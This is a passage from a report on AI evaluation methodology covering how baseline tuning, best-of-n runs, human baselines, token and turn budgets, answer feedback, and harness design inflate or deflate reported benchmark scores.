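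For reasoning models, the baseline is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel's comparison, described earlier, suggests that much of the published lead of the trained models over this baseline also comes from unequal preparation.

### What the best of several runs is worth

If one of two equally good methods gets 20 tuning runs and the other gets one, the first will almost certainly look better, because its developers report the best of 20 scores. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) gives a formula for the size of this effect.

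Let V be the score of one run with randomly chosen settings. The best of n runs is at most v only if every run scores at most v. If the runs are independent, the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)^n. By the same reasoning, the best run falls strictly below v with probability P(V < v)^n. The difference between the two is the probability that the best run scores exactly v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score:

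E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

A method that scores 70, 71 or 72 with equal probability averages 71 on a single run. The best of two runs is 70 with probability 1/9, 71 with probability 3/9 and 72 with probability 5/9, so its expected score is 71.4.

For scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the expected gain over a single run is:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
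|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (points) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

With 20 runs against one, the new method should therefore lead by about 1.9 points even if it is no better. If the baseline got five runs, the expected lead would still be 1.87 − 1.16 = 0.71 points. The expected lead is proportional to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of three points, the 1.9-point lead would be 5.6 points.

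Part of that 1.87-point gain is luck. Suppose half of the variance comes from the settings and half from chance, such as the random starting point of training. Then half of the gain (0.93 points) would disappear if someone retrained the winning version and tested it on new data. The other half would remain because the search did find better settings, but the baseline would have gained just as much from 20 runs of its own.

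A reader who can't re-run anything can use the table for a rough correction. If a paper reports a lead of 2.5 points from the best of 20 runs against a single baseline run, with a scatter of one point, about 0.6 points can be credited to the method. This assumes that both methods have the same scatter and that the baseline's run was a typical draw. A default setting may be much worse than a typical draw, as with the 12-point gap that Brigato and colleagues found, and then the correction is far too small. The formula also assumes that settings are chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to tuners that choose each trial based on earlier results, such as the one that Melis and colleagues used.

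Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them from the runs they have. With B runs sorted from worst to best, the 2019 method gives the i-th run the weight (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n. If five runs score 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72, the expected best of two (n = 2) is 70.8. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased. It is too low because the calculation can draw the same run twice. The paper's alternative averages over pairs of different runs and gives 71.0.

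The biased estimate is sometimes the better choice. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, ran 100 trials each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials and checked which classifier seemed better. The unbiased estimate picked the wrong one more often than the biased estimate did, because it varies more from sample to sample. When n equals B, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, which is what most papers report. Neither estimate can show how a method would score with more runs than have been made.

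### A case in which tuning explained little

Not every new method is a tuned version of an old one. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve it. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent, improved the scores by 10.4% on average. A sceptic would guess that the agent merely fixed poor settings in the published models.

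Zhong and colleagues tested this in two ways. They checked whether the original researchers had tuned the 20 models, and found that ten had been tuned to some extent, seven of them through an explicit search. Then they reran the agent on six benchmarks with the same 12 hours and eight processors, but let it change only the settings, using standard search software.

| Benchmark | Original model tuned? | Average gain, agent free to change anything | Gain, settings search only |
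|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (physics) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (astronomy) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Settings search recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and around a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains. The shares on Mars-Bench and PFDelta are small because the agent's other changes helped so much. Search raised the scores on those two by more than it did on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, even though the latter are the benchmarks whose models nobody had tuned (second column).

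On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the image-detection network with a different one. On PFDelta, it rewrote the training objective to include the physical error that the benchmark measures, an idea that produced the large gain in only two of four runs. These are changes of method that tuning would not have produced. They still count as elicitation effort in the broad sense, because the networks and training objectives already existed or were easy to write down, and someone had to spend time trying them. Anyone comparing methods at equal effort has to state which kinds of change they allow.

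### Running a comparison at equal effort

The procedure that these studies point to has five steps.

1. Choose a unit for the budget: number of runs, computing time or working hours. In one experiment in *Show Your Work*, a run took 1.6 seconds for a simple statistical classifier and 39 seconds for a neural network, so 50 runs each meant very different amounts of computing.
2. Give each method its own search range and publish it. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again.
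3. Search at random with the same budget for every method, and choose the winner on validation data that is separate from the test.
4. Retrain each winner several times from different starting points, then report the average test score and its spread.
5. Plot the expected best validation score against the budget for both methods, and state the conclusion together with the budget at which it holds.

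A long search can overfit the validation data, which is why the third step needs a separate test. Zhong and colleagues let one agent work for three days on a model that forecasts forest carbon. It trained dozens of networks and blended their predictions, choosing from 1,449 candidates. The error on the validation data fell by 37%, but the error on the test was 25% higher than the starting model's.

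The last step matters because the best method can depend on the tuning budget. In *Show Your Work*, a simple classifier was the better choice with fewer than ten tuning runs, but a neural network was better with more. At 50 runs, the classifier's best validation score was 39.8% and the neural network's was 40.5%. Someone with time for five runs who saw only those two scores would choose the neural network, which was the worse option at that budget.

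Papers often don't contain enough information to reconstruct any of this. *Show Your Work* examined 50 language-technology papers from 2018. Of these, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. A reader who knows the budgets were unequal can still draw a conclusion if the method with less tuning won, because more tuning would only increase its lead. If the method with more tuning won, the cause could be either the method or the tuning.

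Equal budgets don't remove all the unfairness. Researchers know from years of experience roughly where a popular method's good settings lie, so they can search a narrow range. They have no such experience with a new method, so its search may waste most of its runs on poor settings. This favours old baselines, the reverse of the usual bias. *Show Your Work* concludes that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, which is another reason to publish the search ranges.

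The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Reproducing the experiments of Lucic and colleagues takes about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. Brigato and colleagues allotted 900 trials to every method across their six datasets. A search of that size is infeasible for large language models. Wen and colleagues instead tuned small models thoroughly, identified which settings change with size, and fitted a formula that predicts the right values for a larger model. They checked the formula with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came very close to the best ones. They made no such check for the rival optimizers at that size, so some of the shrinking advantage could still be due to settings that were slightly off.

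Someone without the resources for any of this should at least tune the baseline's learning rate. It was among the settings that mattered most in both Wen's and Brigato's work, and tuning it with a handful of runs takes much less compute than a full search.

### What this does to estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computing power because the methods are better. The re-tuning studies show that multiplying the gains papers report can greatly overestimate this progress. Suppose three optimizer papers each claim a 2× speedup over AdamW with the GPT-3 recipe. Multiplying their claims gives 8×. But if tuning makes AdamW 2× faster and the best of the three beats tuned AdamW by 1.4×, the total available speedup is 2.8×, and the larger factor comes from a learning rate that anyone could have tried in 2020. The three speedups also shouldn't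 be multiplied because a model normally uses only one optimizer at a time.

So the multiplied total is too high, and new methods get credit that belongs to tuning. The tuning is still valuable. When Melis and colleagues brought the LSTM down to 58.3, they beat the best published result for any of the three designs, which was 62.4 for a network more than twice as large. Better settings count as algorithmic progress if we are measuring how much performance people can now get from a given amount of computing, but if we are measuring what the old method could do all along, they show that earlier scores understated it. Correcting those early scores also flattens the trend, which the report covers later.

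It is harder to settle how large a discount to apply. The published studies probably overstate the overall problem, because researchers are more likely to re-tune baselines in fields they already distrust, and findings of illusory progress attract attention. Half of the models that Zhong and colleagues examined had received some tuning, and the baseline in the Soap paper had been tuned properly. But in each of the re-tuning studies above, careful researchers found a large hidden gain in a method that its field regarded as well understood. When a paper doesn't explain how its baseline was tuned, the reported gain is best treated as an upper estimate of what the new method adds.

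### When people are the baseline

Claims that AI has overtaken human experts also depend on a baseline, and a weak human score makes the AI look better just as an untuned baseline does. The testers decide how much time, which tools and what incentives the human participants get. If testers pay a flat fee for an afternoon of unfamiliar questions, some participants will rush. Scores will also be lower than in ordinary practice if testers forbid reference works that every professional uses.

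The agents that improved 20 scientific models each had 12 hours and eight powerful processors per run. Nobody knows how many hours the human researchers had put into the published models, and for ten of the models they had not searched the settings at all. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human comparison group because they could not get the right experts for long enough. Their result shows that agents can quickly improve on published work, but not whether experts with the same processors and another 12 hours would have done better.

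The number of attempts matters here too. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents beat the published result, but this counts only the best agent each time. Claude Opus alone did so on 18 benchmarks, and OpenAI's Codex on 16. Four independent human teams would also have had more successes between them than any one team.

In the invented study of drug interactions, the pharmacists found 85% of the dangerous combinations on average. Suppose there were ten pharmacists, their scores had a standard deviation of five points, and a newer model scored 88% in the best of its ten runs. A report that compared the model's best run with the pharmacists' average would conclude that AI beats pharmacists by 3 points. But the best of ten pharmacists should score about 85 + 1.54 × 5 = 92.7%, almost 5 points above the model's best run. Comparing the two averages would also be fair, and the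 result would be steadier because averages depend less on luck.

Time is harder to match, because a model can read a prescription in a second and a pharmacist can't. Giving both the same number of minutes favours the model, while giving both the same amount of money makes the result depend on wages and that month's computing prices. Measuring both at several time limits and plotting the results works better, as it does for two methods at several tuning budgets, because the one that leads at one limit can trail at another. In the earlier research that Zhong and colleagues review, agents matched or beat human experts on short, well-defined tasks but fell behind when both had more time.

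The right level of human effort depends on the claim, as it does for models. A pharmacy deciding whether to install the system needs to know how its staff perform on a normal working day, with their usual database and interruptions. A claim that AI exceeds what human experts can do should be tested against well-paid specialists with good tools, practice on similar questions, and enough time that more wouldn't help.

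## Raising the computing budget until the curve flattens

A fair test also gives the model enough working time, which testers usually measure in tokens. When a model works on a task over many steps, the harness counts all the tokens the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, and stops the attempt once the total reaches the token budget. Some tests then mark the attempt as failed, while others, such as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, make the model submit its work as it stands. Either way, a program that was one correction short of working can score zero, the same as one that was far from working.

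In some tests, nearly all failures are runs that reached a step limit. In one part of *DuplexWorld* (2026), a voice assistant guides a walker to a destination. In the realistic setting, 110 conversations ended without the walker arriving. Of these, 104 reached the step limit, and in the other six the walker went to the wrong place. A score of zero on such a test is a lower bound and is weak evidence of what the assistant could do.

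Raising the step limit shows how much it was lowering the score. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with 100 steps and 76.5% with 200. At the higher limit, 29 of the 200 runs still ran out of steps. Even if all 29 had eventually succeeded, the score would have been 86%, so at least 14% of the tasks failed for other reasons, most often because the model gathered the information but never wrote it up. Scores on some tests hardly depend on the limit. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, most unfinished runs ended because the agent stopped by itself.

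### Why a budget removes the longest tasks first

The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve a task against the time a skilled person would take, for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

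Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens and the budget is 5 million. If that minimum grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), the budget is enough for tasks of up to 2.5 hours. With an exponent of 0.7, it is enough for tasks of up to 3.7 hours. Longer tasks will probably fail however good the model is at that kind of work, while short tasks get a full attempt. If half of the benchmark's tasks take more than four hours, the score can't rise much above 50%.

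Variation around this trend is large. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than even an exponent of 1 would predict, so they are a poor guide for setting a budget.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a larger budget can raise a score. The model may have room to finish long tasks that always needed that many tokens, or it may do better on the same task by working on it for longer. Evaluators can only tell these apart by looking at individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues did this for two sets of agent tests in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and found that successes on a given task tend to come at similar token counts. Much of the smooth rise in a benchmark's average therefore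 comes from the budget becoming large enough for one task after another.

### Cybersecurity tests with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, small budgets did little to distort estimates, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each ran some of its private cybersecurity tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the model and the response it gets. Both used context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that a run can exceed the amount of text the model can hold at once.

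When the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, agents solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. Reaching 40% at the same rate would take about 180 million tokens.

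An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to pin down success rates, so the 8% is approximate. A model that solves a task in one run out of ten may solve it late just by chance. AISI also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness. An international testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found almost no gain for one model on a cybersecurity benchmark when its budget went from 2.5 to 5 million tokens. But that test only doubled the budget, while the gains in the AISI study appeared with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

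### Seven benchmarks under similar conditions

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, asked whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks on a computer's command line.
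- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software.
- FrontierMath: 12 problems in advanced mathematics.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): 100 expert-level questions, none of them multiple-choice.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 difficult medical conversations.

They also used existing AISI data on 71 short cybersecurity tasks and one long exercise of 32 steps, for ten and five models.

On the five main benchmarks, every model ran in the same simple harness, with compaction and a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model got five runs per task in each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench. A second model ended the run if the first kept submitting the same answer.

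The researchers compared scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the larger budget. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
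| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little room for improvement beyond the usual budget. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because they stopped raising the budget soon after that point. Scores were still rising by about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, much faster than on SWE-Bench Pro. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports gains of about 25% on the two benchmarks because it measures from 1 million tokens. Readers therefore need both the starting and final budgets to interpret a reported gain.

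To decide whether a curve had flattened, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as flat if the score rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. On the short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while most newer ones kept improving. In the long cybersecurity exercise, the oldest of the five models flattened at a low score and the newest at a high one.

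On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, which more thinking can't supply. The harness may also have suited the task badly, or the model that graded the answers may have missed improvements. McFadyen and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

The test for flatness is stricter than it looks, because one point per tenfold increase in budget is only 0.3 points over the final doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to make a curve count as rising. One lucky run can do the same on a small benchmark. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success adds 1.7 points, a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

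### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or on ten separate attempts of 1 million each. In a long attempt, the model can build on earlier steps and fix its mistakes. With separate attempts, the model can't use what it found in earlier ones, but it gets a fresh start if it took a wrong path.

Whether one long attempt or several short ones work better depends on how many tokens the task needs. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task with 1 million tokens, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the task needs at least 3 million tokens, all ten fail, and only the long attempt can succeed. This is a practical problem because Jorgensen and colleagues found similar token counts on individual tasks, so repeating an attempt that is too short rarely helps.

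McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's maximum budget, averaging the results over the six models. They counted the ten short attempts as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
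| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high. The differences between the grading model's scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. If these errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.2 would pass 23% of the time, but at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. They do in an average, but a rule that accepts any success out of ten favors the errors that raise scores. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces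 the problem but doesn't remove it. On HLE, the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the gain there is more reliable.

### What happens when the model learns whether it is right

On HLE, allowing more than one answer added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

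Feedback can overstate what a model could do alone because the tester supplies part of the solution. Suppose a model narrows a question down to five possible answers but can't tell which is right. Without feedback, it would choose correctly 20% of the time. With feedback, it can try each answer in turn and will always succeed within five tries. McFadyen and colleagues removed HLE's multiple-choice questions for this reason.

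Even the scores without feedback include some of this help, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, including answers that the model later replaced. When only the first or last answer counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. There was none on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggests that another model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

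Whether feedback belongs in the test depends on the work. A programmer can run a program's tests, and a mathematician can have software check a formal proof, so a model doing this work would get feedback in practice. A patient asking for medical advice has no answer key to check the advice against, so the fairest score for that kind of work is based on the model's final answer. A tester who isn't sure can report scores with and without feedback, and the difference shows how much a reliable checker helps.

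### Sweeping the budget

To find out whether a budget was large enough, the tester measures performance at many budgets and plots a capability curve. One set of runs can supply the whole curve. The tester gives every run the largest budget available and records the token count at which it first succeeds. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. If the budget axis is logarithmic, equal gains from each doubling appear as a straight line.

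Estimating a model's performance at small budgets from long runs assumes that it works the same way whatever its budget. METR (2026) points out that it may not, just as people plan a day's work differently from a week's. METR recommends telling the model its budget, but says nobody yet knows how much difference this makes. If a model would work faster with a small budget, a curve taken from long runs will understate its performance at that budget. A few separate short runs in which the model knows the limit are a good check for this.

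Training can also change how a model uses its budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a small open model on competition mathematics. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the model ran out of tokens before finishing 95% of its answers. After training with a cap of 4,000, it ran out on only 1%, but a model trained this way loses some of the improvement from larger budgets. A curve that flattens early may therefore reflect how the developer trained the model, in which case further training could change the curve.

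The tester then calculates the slope over the last doubling and checks how the failed runs ended. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls but barely changed from 10 to 15. Failures from hitting the limit fell sharply at first and then only slightly, which suggests that the remaining failures had other causes. If the score is flat but many runs are still hitting some limit, the plateau is suspect.

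If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its last value is a lower bound and should be reported as one, for example as "at least 46% at 8 million tokens". A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit, but only for that model in that harness. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, most of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating its answer. The model might have solved more problems in a harness that pushed it to try something new.

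### A plateau caused by a turn limit

Suppose a tester gives a model 20 tasks and runs each five times. The model works until it succeeds or the harness stops it. It uses about 40,000 tokens per turn, and the harness has a 50-turn limit that the tester has forgotten.

| Token budget | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 runs, 50-turn limit | 2 | 10 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
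| Successes in 100 runs, no turn limit | 2 | 10 | 24 | 38 | 46 |
| Cost per success, no turn limit | $24.80 | $9.70 | $7.50 | $8.40 | $11.90 |

With the turn limit, the curve looks flat from 2 million tokens onward. The slope over the last doubling is zero, so the tester concludes that the model can do about a quarter of the tasks. But 50 turns of 40,000 tokens are 2 million tokens, so no run used more than that, whatever its budget. The tester could find the problem in the run records, because all 76 failures ended on turn 50. Without the turn limit, the score reaches 46% and the slope is (46 − 38)/0.301, or about 27 points per tenfold increase in budget. In a real test, turns vary in length, so the curve would bend gradually and look even more like a natural plateau.

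Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also rose with a larger budget. In early results from Scale AI, which created the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.65% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solved 23.26%. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, its older entries were limited to 50 turns and had a cost cap. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists 42.70% for Sonnet 4 and 36.30% for GPT-5 with 250 turns and no cost cap. Sonnet 4's score more than doubled, moving it from nearly 6 points behind GPT-5 to more than 6 ahead. Both limits changed, so the higher turn limit may not explain all of the gain.

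Readers usually can't check for this problem. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of scores on their seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, 47 did not report a time limit, and 57 did not report a turn limit.

### The cheapest budget for a success

The last row of the example shows the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It assumes that tokens cost $1 per million and that successes fall, on average, halfway between one budget and the next. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p runs on average, so the cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by p.

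Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can hide a capability that is affordable to use. On one of its cybersecurity challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. An attacker who can keep trying without consequences may find either price acceptable, but the success rate matters more if one failure would alert the defenders.

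These estimates can be very uncertain. The 4.16% rate matches one success in 24 runs. If that is its source, a second success would have roughly halved the $965, and with no successes there would have been no estimate. Irregular also asks testers to state how much they spent on tasks that no run solved, because failure after $10,000 of tokens is much more informative than failure after $2.

The successful runs on that second challenge cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because a successful run stops when it reaches its goal and failed runs often continue to the limit. Stopping every run at $10 would save a lot of money. If all the successes came before that point, the cost per success would fall to at most $240.

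This is why cost per success usually falls and then rises as the budget grows. It starts high because almost nothing succeeds on a very small budget, and it rises again because most of the money in a large budget goes to runs that have already gone wrong. In the example, the lowest cost per success is $7.50, at 2 million tokens. AISI suggests using this low point to choose a budget that gets the most information without overspending. That budget suits someone who wants cheap successes, but it is too small to show what the model can do. Nearly half of the successes in the example come after 2 million tokens, at about $17 for each additional one. A tester who stopped at the low point would report a 24% success rate for a model that can reach at least 46%.

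### How far these results reach

The strongest evidence for large budgets comes from cybersecurity, software and mathematics, where a model can often check its own work. AISI thinks gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable, and the HealthBench results fit that pattern. But HealthBench is a single benchmark with a noisy grader, so it is weak evidence about medicine and even weaker evidence about law or management. The newest model in McFadyen and colleagues' data dates from April 2026, and the curves for later models may flatten at other budgets.

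Large sweeps are also expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. At the $10 average of AISI's long cybersecurity runs, the same number would cost about $217,000. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, or at most 20 million tokens in total. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to nearly 27 billion. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs are better for ranking models than for finding their limits.

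A newer model can have a better curve for a whole benchmark and still do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An estimate of the capability frontier on a particular task should therefore include older models, even when a newer one has the higher average. Computing budgets also affect estimates of time horizons and their doubling times, which a later section covers.

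McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness so that others could repeat their tests. A harness built for the task might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

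## Choosing the software around the model

A large token budget helps only if the harness lets the model build on its earlier work. Changing the harness can raise a score by tens of points or have no effect, so anyone correcting an estimate needs a way to predict which will happen.

### A harness that threw away the model's reasoning

The best-documented large effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a solution that takes more actions earns less.

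OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. These results were strange because Sol had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the official harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted it after the move. The model could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them. If it worked out on move 12 that a switch rotates a wall, then on move 13 it could see that it had pressed the switch, but it would have to deduce the rule again unless it had written the rule in a note. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so by move 300 the record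 of pressing the switch might be gone too.

OpenAI ran the games with two settings it already uses in its products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens, partly because it no longer interpreted the game from scratch every turn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. It published scores only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

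The gain is a factor of 2.9 when both scores come from the same games. Dividing 38.3% by the official 7.8% gives almost 5, but that ratio also reflects a change of games, because official scores come from a semi-private set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those two scores differ in harness and games as well as model.

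### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each reasoning setting:

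| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

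The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in their respective columns and come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the harness makes a difference of 36 to 80 points.

The harness also changes how much the reasoning setting appears to matter. The choice of setting moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by 3 in the Provider Adapter, where scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for differences to appear.

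Every Provider Adapter run cost less than every Standard run. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Adapter runs with more reasoning also cost less, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. A larger budget would have been a poor substitute for the better harness here. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and all twelve runs exceeded that cap.

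Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%) in the Standard harness, which is the strangest result in the table. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With reasoning off, the model may reason in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, while at the low setting it reasons in private and loses the result. As this explanation predicts, low reasoning scores higher than no reasoning in the Provider Adapter, but only by 1.3 points. The gap in the Standard harness could also be due to chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average. Repeating both runs a few times and comparing the length of the notes would help settle the question.

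Later models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

### Comparing across harnesses by accident

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Many reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. TNW admits making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

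Astra's Standard score makes it possible to split the apparent jump of 92.1 points:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The new model accounts for 54.9 points, measured in the Standard harness. The change of harness accounts for the other 37.2, or about 40% of the total. Astra is still far ahead of Sol.

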